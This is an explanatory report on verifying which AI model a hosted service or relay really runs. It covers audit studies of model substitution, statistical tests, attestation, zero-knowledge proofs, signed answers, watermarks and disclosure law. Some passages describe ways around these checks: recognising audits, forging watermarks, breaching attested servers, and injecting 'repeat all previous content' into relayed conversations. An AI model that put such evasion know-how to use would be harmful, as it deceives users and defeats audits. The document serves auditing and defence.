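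The fingerprints are less convincing about which model replaced the advertised one. At two of the services, the models advertised as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, solved 3.3% of the same problems. The services were therefore probably running something much stronger than GLM-4-9B, possibly a model missing from the database or GPT-5 itself with unusual settings. The apparent substitutes were not always worse than the advertised model, as one service's GPT-5 mini looked like the full GPT-5.

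Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint check at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off. If so, customers got the right model with less reasoning than they paid for. According to *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026), earlier audit methods did not provide a way to check reasoning effort.

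A year later, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the real model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times through each relay and five times through the official API. They flagged a relay if its accuracy on at least one model differed enough from the official result.

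| Relay's price | Relays tested | Flagged in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Below the official price | 10 | 7 |
| At or above the official price | 10 | 2 |

The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no link between a relay's price and its loss of accuracy, so paying more is not a reliable way to avoid a bad relay.

Some of the gaps were large. One cheap relay's Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official version. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, it flagged six relays again, but seven of the 35 relay-model combinations they retested had gained or lost a flag. At one relay that charged the official price, Astra matched the official version in the first round but fell about 25 percentage points behind in the second. It sometimes said that the 2025 Nobel Prize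 in Literature had not been awarded yet and sometimes answered the same question correctly. This would make sense if the relay had started sending some requests to an older model.

Neither study shows how often relays in general serve the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues tested only three services in depth. Wu and colleagues did not choose their relays at random, and they left out those that lacked an English interface or did not accept cards or PayPal. They also note that lower accuracy does not prove substitution. One flagged relay reported about 59,500 more input tokens per request than the official API, apparently because it wrapped every request in long instructions for a coding assistant. Those instructions could have lowered the score of a genuine Claude Opus 5.

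### Honest services that fail

Hidden instructions are common, which makes them a serious problem for equality tests. Wang and colleagues counted tokens at 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, where an endpoint is one model offered by one host. The count did not fit the model's standard format at 44% of them, in some cases because the host had added a system prompt.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues changed only the system prompt of five small open models. They tried a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights stayed the same, so every rejection in these 15 comparisons was a false alarm. Gao and colleagues' test rejected three of the five models when the system prompt was just a single space.

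Wang and colleagues proposed comparing the tools a model chooses instead of the words it writes. Many models can now call outside programs, for example to send an email or add a calendar event. The auditor offers several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and records which one the model picks. These preferences come largely from training, and a short system prompt rarely changes them. An audit, which costs less than a dollar, repeats 20 such situations 50 times each and applies the T statistic from the color example.

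All three tests in the table below distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 models, but they differed in how often they rejected a model that had only received a new system prompt. If the alternative to substitution is an honest service with a hidden prompt, the likelihood ratio of a failed test is the rate at which the test rejects a different model divided by the rate at which it rejects the same model with a new prompt.

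| What the test compares | Different models rejected | Same model rejected after a prompt change | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in the text | 630 of 630 | 10 of 15 | 1.5 |
| Ranks of surprising answers | 630 of 630 | 8 of 15 | 1.9 |
| Choice of tools | 630 of 630 | 1 of 15 | 15 |

A text comparison that catches every substitution is therefore almost useless if the service may have added a system prompt. The ratio of 15 for tool choices is much better but uncertain, because one false alarm in 15 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 32%, which would reduce the ratio to about 3.

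Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, had much less success with tool choices. They studied coding agents, which are AI systems that read, edit and run code. Operators may legitimately change many of these agents' settings. The tool-choice test wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even at default settings. Lu and colleagues wrote their own version of the test from its published description, which may account for some of the difference. Gao and colleagues' test and the rank test rejected an honestly labelled Qwen model every time its operator turned reasoning off. The knowledge test that had passed all 16 of its own controls rejected the same model in 67.5% of audits under one of the model's standard reasoning settings.

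Collecting more data makes false alarms more common. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with a single reference setup, making the audit four times as long raised the false alarm rate from 23.7% to 37.0%. A larger sample can reveal smaller differences, including harmless ones caused by a permitted change of settings. Accepting larger differences doesn't help either, because turning reasoning off can change an agent's behavior more than replacing the model with a slightly altered version does.

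Their solution, CertClaim, makes the permitted settings part of the service's claim:

1. The auditor lists every setup the operator may use, such as reasoning on or off, certain system prompts and an officially released compressed version.
2. The auditor runs the real model in each of these setups and records several kinds of evidence, including how the agent works through coding tasks and how it answers separate test questions.
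3. The auditor collects the same evidence from the service.
4. The auditor rejects the claim only if none of the permitted setups can explain all the evidence together.

The last step prevents a service from passing by matching different setups on different tests. A service fails if its agent works like the real model with reasoning on but answers the test questions like the real model with reasoning off, because neither setup matches both results.

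Lu and colleagues tested CertClaim in 18 settings with a total of 44 models, and its false-alarm rate was consistent with the 5% target in every setting. When they compared a substitute with an honest service, the substitute looked more suspicious 99.2% of the time on average under CertClaim, and at most 76.2% under the older methods. CertClaim's lowest result was 87.7%, for models made by blending the advertised model's weights with those of a close relative.

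CertClaim requires someone to decide which versions count as the advertised model. In these experiments, an official 8-bit version of Qwen was permitted, while a more heavily compressed 4-bit version counted as a substitute. Statistics can't determine which versions should count, but a contract between the operator and its customers could specify them.

### Dishonest services that pass

A provider can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and notes that a configuration mistake can also cause it. If a service sends one request in ten to the cheaper model, an auditor who sends 20 requests has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing no answers from it.

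Even 200 requests may not be enough to detect a substitute model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, evaluated the earlier text comparison and the rank test on 143,955 responses from real APIs. The researchers set both tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, then replaced 10% of the answers. With 200 requests, neither test detected the main substitutes for the two models studied, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B.

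Both tests miss about 20 replaced answers out of 200 because they measure the overall distribution of answers. An honest host that changes the temperature, a setting for how random the output is, shifts all 200 answers slightly, and a test must allow for that shift to avoid wrongly flagging the host. Replacing about 20 answers changes the distribution too little to be distinguished from a temperature change.

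The new test, also called API-TAIL, first removes the shift and then looks for individual answers that don't fit. It runs each answer through a local copy of the advertised model and calculates a score:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

For each token t, sₜ is its surprisal, which is higher when the copy gives the token a lower probability. Hₜ is the average surprisal expected under the copy's probabilities, and σₜ² is the variance. A typical answer has a z near 0. The auditor adjusts the copy's temperature until the batch's z values center on 0, then counts the answers whose z is still above 3. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers allowed up to 7 of these in 200, based on tests of the real model with many settings.

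At 26 endpoints that the researchers classified as honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When they replaced 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. The test did poorly when the substitute was the previous version of the same model. In one such case, with long answers, it detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older version.

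API-TAIL also depends on a good list of honest settings. Leaving out one common type, penalties that discourage repetition, raised the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service to 26.9%. Another endpoint, which openly adds its own system prompt, failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

Closely related models are hard to tell apart with other tests too. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, replacing a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 always triggered a flag, but replacing the same share with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, triggered one only 4% of the time.

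A service that recognized an audit could pass it by answering with the advertised model, while using a cheaper one for everybody else. Auditors can make this harder by using prompts that look like normal traffic, as the rank test does, or by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing test questions into real work every day or every few thousand requests, which would also help catch a relay that changes models between audits.

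### Who could audit for users

A developer with accounts at both a relay and the official API could run the multiple-choice test for a few cents. Most chatbot app users could not, because they would have to send hundreds of identical prompts in separate conversations, and the app might add a hidden system prompt or memories of earlier chats to each one. If the answers differed from the official API's, the user could not tell whether the model or the added text was the cause.

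Users of a developer's own app also lack an independent copy of the model to compare the app's answers with. In August 2026, some ChatGPT users suspected that a smaller model was writing answers labeled GPT-5.6 Sol. They could have used OpenAI's API as a reference, but OpenAI runs both the app and the API. Many relay customers use a relay because they can't buy access from the developer, so they can't collect reference answers from it.

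A third party could collect those answers once and use them to test many services. Lu and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or a regulator could be the auditor. A marketplace such as OpenRouter already has access to many hosts of the same model and could remove those that repeatedly fail. A government department could make audits a condition of a contract and require the supplier to list its permitted settings in advance, which CertClaim needs. Zhang and colleagues want conference organizers to have reviewers flag papers that used an undisclosed or unverified relay, and want model developers to give outsiders a simple way to check a relay.

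Some websites test relays for the public, and several relays display "model verification passed" badges. Wu and colleagues reviewed the public descriptions of these monitoring sites and did not find the data on false alarms needed to interpret the scores. Their study doesn't help customers choose a relay, because it withholds the names of all 20 relays. A useful public auditor would publish its error rates and the names of the services it tested, give those services a chance to explain failures, and repeat the tests regularly.

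An auditor can do more if the company running the model cooperates. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking the short reasoning summaries that some models show users. Before the service launches, the auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use words from a secret list more often. Later, the auditor counts those words in a summary to check whether it fits the advertised model. Users would not have to send test questions, but the mark covers only the summary, so a service could still use a different model to generate the answer.

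## Technical proof of which model answered

Auditors who compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy need many answers, and the result is a probability. Someone with a single important answer, such as a summary of a medical record, may want to know which model wrote that one. This takes evidence created along with the answer. A complete proof would meet six requirements:

1. It comes from something other than the model's own words, because a system prompt can make a model give any name.
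2. It identifies particular weights and settings, including the system prompt.
3. It covers this question and this answer, not just the service in general.
4. It survives resale, so a relay can't swap in another model's answer without breaking the proof.
5. The user's own software can check it.
6. It names a company or person who is accountable if it is false.

In a blog post on verifiable inference (inference means running a trained model), Kind points out that the text and settings reaching the model should be the ones the customer sent. Otherwise, a company in between could change the question and pass on the model's genuine answer to the altered version.

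### Signed model files

A cryptographic hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature shows who published the hash. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, launched a common format for signing AI models, which OpenSSF (2025) described as a first step. NVIDIA, which signs models this way, explains the procedure:

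1. The publisher calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so one signature covers all the files together.

A user who downloads the model recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. IBM publishes a short command that does this for its Granite models and confirms that the signature belongs to an IBM address. The address check is essential because the format also accepts certificates that publishers issue to themselves, so a hobbyist could put a valid signature on a file called "Claude".

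Signing requires almost no resources, and it works well for people who run models on their own computers. Publishers must also specify which version they are signing, because a compressed version of a model has a different hash and needs its own signature. But signing fails the third requirement because, as the newsletter aneralabs notes, a published hash does not prove that a hosting company used those weights for a particular request. A signature on the files also can't cover the system prompt, which the operator adds later.

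### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory even the owner of the server cannot read. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret signing key, and the chip uses it to sign a statement about the software it has loaded. This is remote attestation. For a language model it involves both the main processor and the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic:

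1. As the protected machine starts, the main processor hashes the software it loads.
2. Each GPU signs a report that it is genuine and is running in its confidential mode.
3. The main processor signs its own report. In the design described in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), this report contains the GPUs' report, which ties the two together.
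4. The user's software checks the signatures against the manufacturers' keys and compares the hashes with published ones, ideally for source code that anyone can inspect.
5. If everything matches, the user's software encrypts the question so that only the protected machine can read it.

These steps identify the model only if the hashed software includes the weights or checks their hash before loading them. A program that loads whatever file the operator supplies would pass with any model. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that attestation certifies what is installed but does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards. The remedy is a proof of execution, a stronger statement, signed by the hardware, that a particular function ran on a given input and produced a given output.

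According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Nvidia's confidential mode adds less than 7% overhead for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

*Beyond Training* found in September 2026 that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer attested answers through their APIs, although Google and Amazon sold the underlying technology to cloud customers. It estimated that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it.

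Some companies have since moved in this direction to protect customers' data. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere had begun using secure hardware to hide customers' data from itself and from cloud providers. Cohere also plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can check it. On November 25, OpenAI started testing a similar feature, Private Inference, with a small group of customers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). But privacy and identification need different evidence, so a customer can be confident that nobody is reading a prompt without knowing whether GPT-6.2 Astra or the cheaper Sol is answering it.

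Smaller providers already sell attested inference, and some of them had a bad November. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes three cases:

- At Phala, attackers breached a server that was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.
- At NEAR AI, the hardware worked but the software inside it had a flaw. A route for updating the model's weights had no password, and an attacker got through NEAR's proxy and ran malicious code.
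- Venice, which resells access to such providers, rewrote a key that traveled outside the encryption. Anyone who controlled Venice's servers could have substituted their own key and read the answers.

The NEAR AI case is the most relevant to identifying a model, because an operator who can update the weights while a server is running can change the model after the start-up check. Publishing the code did not reliably expose flaws. The company teemoon had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images and noticed the missing password in August, but it missed the two flaws that the attacker combined. The Venice problem went unnoticed in four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own.

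### Mathematical proof that a model computed the answer

A provider can also prove mathematically that particular weights produced an answer. The user doesn't have to repeat the calculation, because checking a result can take much less work than producing it. Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and there is a well-known shortcut for checking it. To test a claim that A × B = C, pick a random list of numbers r and see whether

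A(Br) = Cr

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and someone claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. With r = (1, 2), A(Br) is (63, 143) but Cr is (63, 145), so the claim is false. For large matrices, this check takes far fewer steps than a full multiplication. If each number in r is chosen at random from two billion possibilities, and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime of about that size, a false C passes with probability at most about one in two billion.

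Modern proof systems extend this idea to a whole model. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would insist on. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced such a system, FlashProve, on November 2. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) summarizes its two stages. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the weights that prevents it from switching to different ones later. Preparing the commitment takes roughly 39 minutes, but the provider can reuse it for some 16 million requests. Then, for each request, a GPU produces a proof that the committed model generated the tokens.

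Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. It proved about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, so FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast.

Older results show roughly how quickly the field has moved. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 2,646 seconds per token on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Speeds still vary widely. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, took 104 seconds without a GPU.

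The table compares FlashProve with zkLLM (2024) and Sable. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the Sable figures come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026).

| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
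| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 to 21 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds | No |

FlashProve's 9 seconds per request is an average over a batch that takes almost four minutes to prove. Proving one request alone takes about a minute. Users would therefore get the answer first and the proof later. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which is too few for a long conversation.

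The larger obstacle is that proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. Sable's overhead is 41 to 50 times, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. However, Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models.

Proofs also differ in what they cover. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the most probable one to follow the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random choices that models make when they write, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as a complete, shorter one. Sable checks every token, the random choices and the stopping point. Solberg is describing a competing system, but readers can confirm these design differences in the published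 code.

The model in the proof also differs from the one companies run. AI services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results, and the rounding can change with the hardware or the number of requests processed together. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by proving the computations of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most probable token at 86.3% of positions. A company that wanted exact proofs would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers.

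*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's prototype, leaves the normal service unchanged, records the calculation, and checks random samples of it within a tolerance for rounding. If a tenth of the work is wrong, checking 100 samples has a 99.997% chance of catching it. But Song's guarantee has to hold even if a dishonest provider makes an enormous number of attempts, so the proof needs more samples and has to tolerate some wrong work. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take about 6.6 times the computing resources.

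An important advantage of Song's design is that the commitment includes the hidden system prompt as well as the weights, so the proof can show, without revealing the prompt's text, that the operator used the prompt it committed to. But the prototype took about 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof with Qwen3-0.6B, a model hundreds of times smaller than Maverick. The mathematical proof that the design's fastest version keeps everything secret is also unfinished.

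Some methods require less computation but give weaker guarantees. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorCommitments* that their method adds less than 1% to the provider's running time on a Llama 2 model.

Programming errors could undermine any of these systems. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that the paper, the Lean version and the working code are separate descriptions of the system, and that the team does not promise they match. Anthropic calls FlashProve "intermediate progress".

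### Signed answers

A much simpler option is for the developer to sign each answer. The signature would cover a hash of everything that matters:

signature = Sign(developer's secret key, H(question, answer, model version, settings, system prompt, time))

H is the hash function. Anyone with the developer's public key could check the result in a fraction of a second, and changing a single word of the answer would make the check fail. Including the question stops a relay from attaching an old signed answer to a new request.

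Song objects that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating users want to detect. That is a good objection if users suspect the developer. OpenAI could have signed every answer from GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026 while accidentally giving it less time to reason. The objection is much weaker if they suspect a relay, because a relay that sells Claude Opus 5 and runs a cheaper model can't produce Anthropic's signature. The failed audits of relays suggest that a good deal of the substitution happens at resale.

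Signed answers also make developers easier to hold accountable. A customer who later discovers that a developer mislabeled its model could show a court or regulator a signed false statement, which is better evidence than a screenshot. For most relay users, signing would be the best value of the methods here, since it costs almost nothing and needs no special hardware.

Signed answers are not yet in wide use for hosted models. Sharif has submitted a draft standard to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical rules. The draft combines signed weights, attestation that ties a signing key to a particular running model, and a signature on each output. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the task force has not adopted this one as a standard.

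### Content credentials and watermarks

Signed records are already common for AI-generated images. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard for content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a file. A credential can record which tool made an image, how people edited it, and a hash of the content. OpenAI began attaching credentials to ChatGPT's images in early 2024. It warned at the time that most social media sites remove this data from uploaded files, and a screenshot doesn't include it either.

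Readers can therefore conclude little from a missing credential. A valid one is good evidence of who signed the file, but the signer decides how precisely to name the model. Credentials also work better for files than for chat answers, which people usually copy as plain text.

A watermark stays in the text itself. In the method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens before each new token, and the software nudges the model toward green ones. To look for the watermark, someone with the key counts the green tokens and calculates

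z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, g is how many are green, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. If half the vocabulary is green for each token, an unmarked 200-token answer should contain about 100 green tokens. An answer with 130 has a z of about 4.2, and about one in 90,000 unmarked answers would score that high.

Short answers contain too few tokens for watermark detection, and rewording removes much of the watermark. Google watermarks text from its Gemini app with a related method, SynthID, but a detector can only show that a text probably came from Google's system, not which version of Gemini produced it.

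A model can pick up another model's watermark from its training data, just as it can pick up a false name. Gu and colleagues, in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), trained models on watermarked text and found that the models learned to produce the watermark themselves. A watermark that seems to come from one company's model could therefore come from another model trained on its output. Someone could also forge a watermark deliberately. Jovanović and colleagues, in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), imitated several for less than $50 each. Watermarks are more useful for flagging AI-written text than for proving which model wrote it.

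### Identifiers for AI agents

When an AI agent books a table or buys a ticket, the people and websites it deals with never chose to use it, but they need to know who is responsible for it. Agents can carry signed identifiers for this purpose. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signed its requests to websites so that a site could confirm where they came from. In March 2026, the identity company World and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released AgentKit, which BlockEden.xyz describes as a way for agents to carry cryptographic proof that a human is behind them.

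An identifier like this meets the sixth requirement but not the second, because the operator can replace the agent's model and keep the identifier, just as StateChat kept its name.

### From the weights to the screen

In an invented example, a student uses a homework app called Larkspur, which displays a badge reading "Powered by Claude Opus 5.5". Larkspur buys access from a relay, which claims to buy it from Anthropic. The answer passes through five links, and any of them can introduce a false label.

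| Link | How the label could become false | What would reveal it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone alters or compresses the files | A signed hash | A publisher that signs the wrong files |
| Server | The host loads a cheaper model | Attestation that covers the weights, or a mathematical proof | A flaw in the approved software; settings outside the proof |
| Relay | The relay sends the question to another model | Anthropic's signature on the question and answer | Extra instructions, if nobody compares the signed question with the original |
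| App | Larkspur rewrites the answer | A check of the signature against the text on the screen | Instructions that Larkspur added to the question |
| Screen | Larkspur draws a badge with nothing behind it | A check by the browser or phone | A student who ignores the result |

A signature from Anthropic would help this student most, because it covers both the relay and the app. But Larkspur could still draw its own green check mark, so the result of checking the signature has to appear somewhere the app can't draw, just as a browser shows the web address in its own bar.

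The relay can also do harm without changing the model. The security researcher KTibow, whom Miller quotes, reported that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction such as "repeat all previous content" into conversations that Venice described as end-to-end encrypted. A proof that the right weights produced the answer would have remained valid despite the inserted instruction.

Larkspur's system prompt is an even more ordinary problem. Suppose Larkspur uses it to instruct the model to answer in under 50 words, never criticize a textbook publisher that sponsors the app, and call itself Larkspur. The badge would be accurate and every proof about the weights would pass, but the student would get quite different answers from those in Anthropic's own app. A proof covers the system prompt only if the operator also commits to that text. Larkspur could publish a hash of its prompt and let an independent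 reviewer read the original. The student's software could then confirm that the prompt had not changed since the review.

Some of what appears on the screen may come from other models that search the web, filter the answer or summarize the main model's reasoning. Song excludes reasoning summaries and outside filters from the first version of FlashProve-Next, and suggests committing to each of these extra models separately.

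### Secrecy, broken hardware and cost

Developers worry that proofs will expose trade secrets. Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs are designed to prevent this, and secure hardware keeps weights encrypted even on a customer's own machines. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes an open format, the Weight Custody Manifest, under which a developer releases its weights only to an approved serving program. The format is at an early stage. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

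A proof that identifies the model would also reveal the operator's supplier, but the operator could share it confidentially with only an auditor or a large customer.

Attacks on secure hardware are a more serious problem. *πCreds* (2026) lists attacks that forged attestations on AMD's system and gave a malicious host access to the protected memory in Intel's. Researchers have also extracted a chip's signing key by placing a device between the processor and its memory, which makes the attestation worthless. Chip makers don't promise to prevent physical attacks like this, even though a dishonest host would have physical access to the machine. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the host rents its computers from a large cloud company that would gain nothing from helping it cheat. Despite these weaknesses, attestation makes cheating much harder, since without it a host could swap models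 by changing one line in a settings file.

Mathematical proofs don't depend on the chip, but few customers would pay 70 to 95 times as much for every answer. Proving only a sample may be enough. FlashProve creates its proofs after the fact, so a provider could sign every answer immediately and later prove a random one in a thousand, which would add roughly 7% to 10% to its GPU time. A provider that had faked 3,000 answers would then have about a 95% chance of being caught (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The customer or an auditor would have to choose the sample after the provider had committed to its answers. Otherwise, the provider could fake only the ones it knew nobody would check.

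### Who certifies, and who looks

Attestation gives a few chip makers a lot of power. Song points out that it ties the service to particular Nvidia-style confidential GPUs and does not extend to Google's or Amazon's own AI chips. If large customers started requiring it, small hosts with older hardware would lose business even if they were honest.

Browsers trust a limited number of companies to certify that a website controls its web address. In 2011 an intruder at one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, issued false certificates for Google, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and certifiers later began recording certificates in public logs where anyone can spot a false one. Prices also fell, and since 2015 a nonprofit service, Let's Encrypt, has issued certificates for free. Certification for AI models could also use public logs and free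 certificates. The signing format for model files already lets publishers choose among several kinds of certifier.

Experience with websites gives less reason to expect users to act on technical proof. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary tasks on a banking site. When the researchers removed the signs of a secure connection, none of the customers withheld their passwords. The researchers then removed a picture that each customer had chosen to show that the site was genuine, and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still logged in.

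Browsers also used to show a company's legal name beside the address if the company had bought a more expensive certificate. Thompson and colleagues, in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), found that users of Google's Chrome behaved much the same when this name disappeared. Google then moved the name out of the address bar.

People also misread the badges they do notice. When Google announced in 2023 that it would replace Chrome's padlock icon, it said that only 11% of participants in its research had correctly understood what the padlock meant. The padlock showed that the connection was secure, but phishing sites can have secure connections too. Users could easily make the same mistake with a "verified model" badge and take it to mean that the answer is correct.

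A badge's meaning also depends on the issuer's rules. Twitter's blue check mark once meant that the company had confirmed who owned a prominent account. In November 2022, Twitter began selling the mark for $8 a month. Someone bought one for an account posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free.

These failures are a strong reason not to rely on users to inspect a badge, but a weaker reason to reject proof itself. Software can instead check every answer and refuse to display a model's name when the check fails, as browsers block a page with an invalid certificate. Developers who buy from relays could build the same check into their programs. Outside evaluators could use it to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets, one of the uses Anthropic proposes for FlashProve.

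## What the law requires companies to disclose

If a company says nothing about its model, software has no claim to verify. The law could require the company to disclose that an AI is answering, who provides the AI, or which model it is. Most of the rules in force in December 2026 require companies to disclose that an AI is answering, but very few require them to tell ordinary chatbot users the model's name.

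### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires companies that provide chatbots to design them so that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person (European Commission, *Article 50*). The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say the notice must reveal the "artificial, non-human nature" of whatever is answering, but they do not require it to name the model or its developer.

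Under the guidelines, a notice that only mentions the underlying technology, such as "this system uses LLMs", is not enough. A homework app could display an accurate "Powered by Claude Opus 5.5" badge and still break the rule if nothing else told students that they were talking to an AI. The notice "You are interacting with an AI system" would comply, even though it doesn't name the model or its developer.

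According to the guidelines, an AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts should also disclose the person it is acting for. The other side would then know whom a deal would bind, but not which model negotiated it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Act makes the provider of a white-labelled product accountable for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a provider as an organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name or trademark. A travel company that commissions a chatbot and puts its own brand on it is the provider, even if another company trained the model. Customers who see the brand know whom to complain to. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide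 turnover.

Article 50 also requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers of systems already on the market in August had until December 2 to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The mark only has to show that the content came from an AI.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June, goes further. It recommends adding the names of the system and its provider, and the identifier and version of the underlying model, to a file's metadata where technically feasible (PLMJ, *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content*, 2026). But IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media, points out that this measure is optional and that companies following the code should leave out "business-sensitive information". A company that considers its choice of supplier confidential could therefore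 sign the code and omit the model's name.

The recommendation is also of little use in a chat. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code accepts one other kind of mark for text, such as a watermark. A chatbot's images could therefore come with the model's name and version, but its written answers would not.

The Act requires much fuller disclosure between companies. *Article 53*, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that want to build on them. *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's release date, license, architecture and number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers can still protect trade secrets. Those that release their weights and other details under an open license are exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic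 risk.

The travel company can therefore learn how many parameters its chatbot's model has, but it does not have to tell its customers whose model it is. The documentation describes the model the developer sells, so if the travel company buys access through a relay, it can't tell from the documents whether the relay is running that model.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act has the most detailed requirement for naming a system, but it doesn't apply to text. The legislature passed the act in 2024, and its main duties took effect on August 2, 2026. Another law, SB 1000, rewrote much of the act on September 30, effective immediately.

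Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the current rules. Providers of publicly accessible AI systems must embed a hidden label in the images, video and audio that their systems create or alter, as far as this is technically feasible. The label has to give:

- the provider's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the time and date
- a unique identifier
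- whether the system created the content or altered it

The label can contain this information or link to a permanent web page that does. The act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold.

The word "system" is somewhat open to interpretation. A company might give the name and version of its product instead of those of the model inside it, and "ChatGPT" with a product version number would be less informative than the name of a particular image model.

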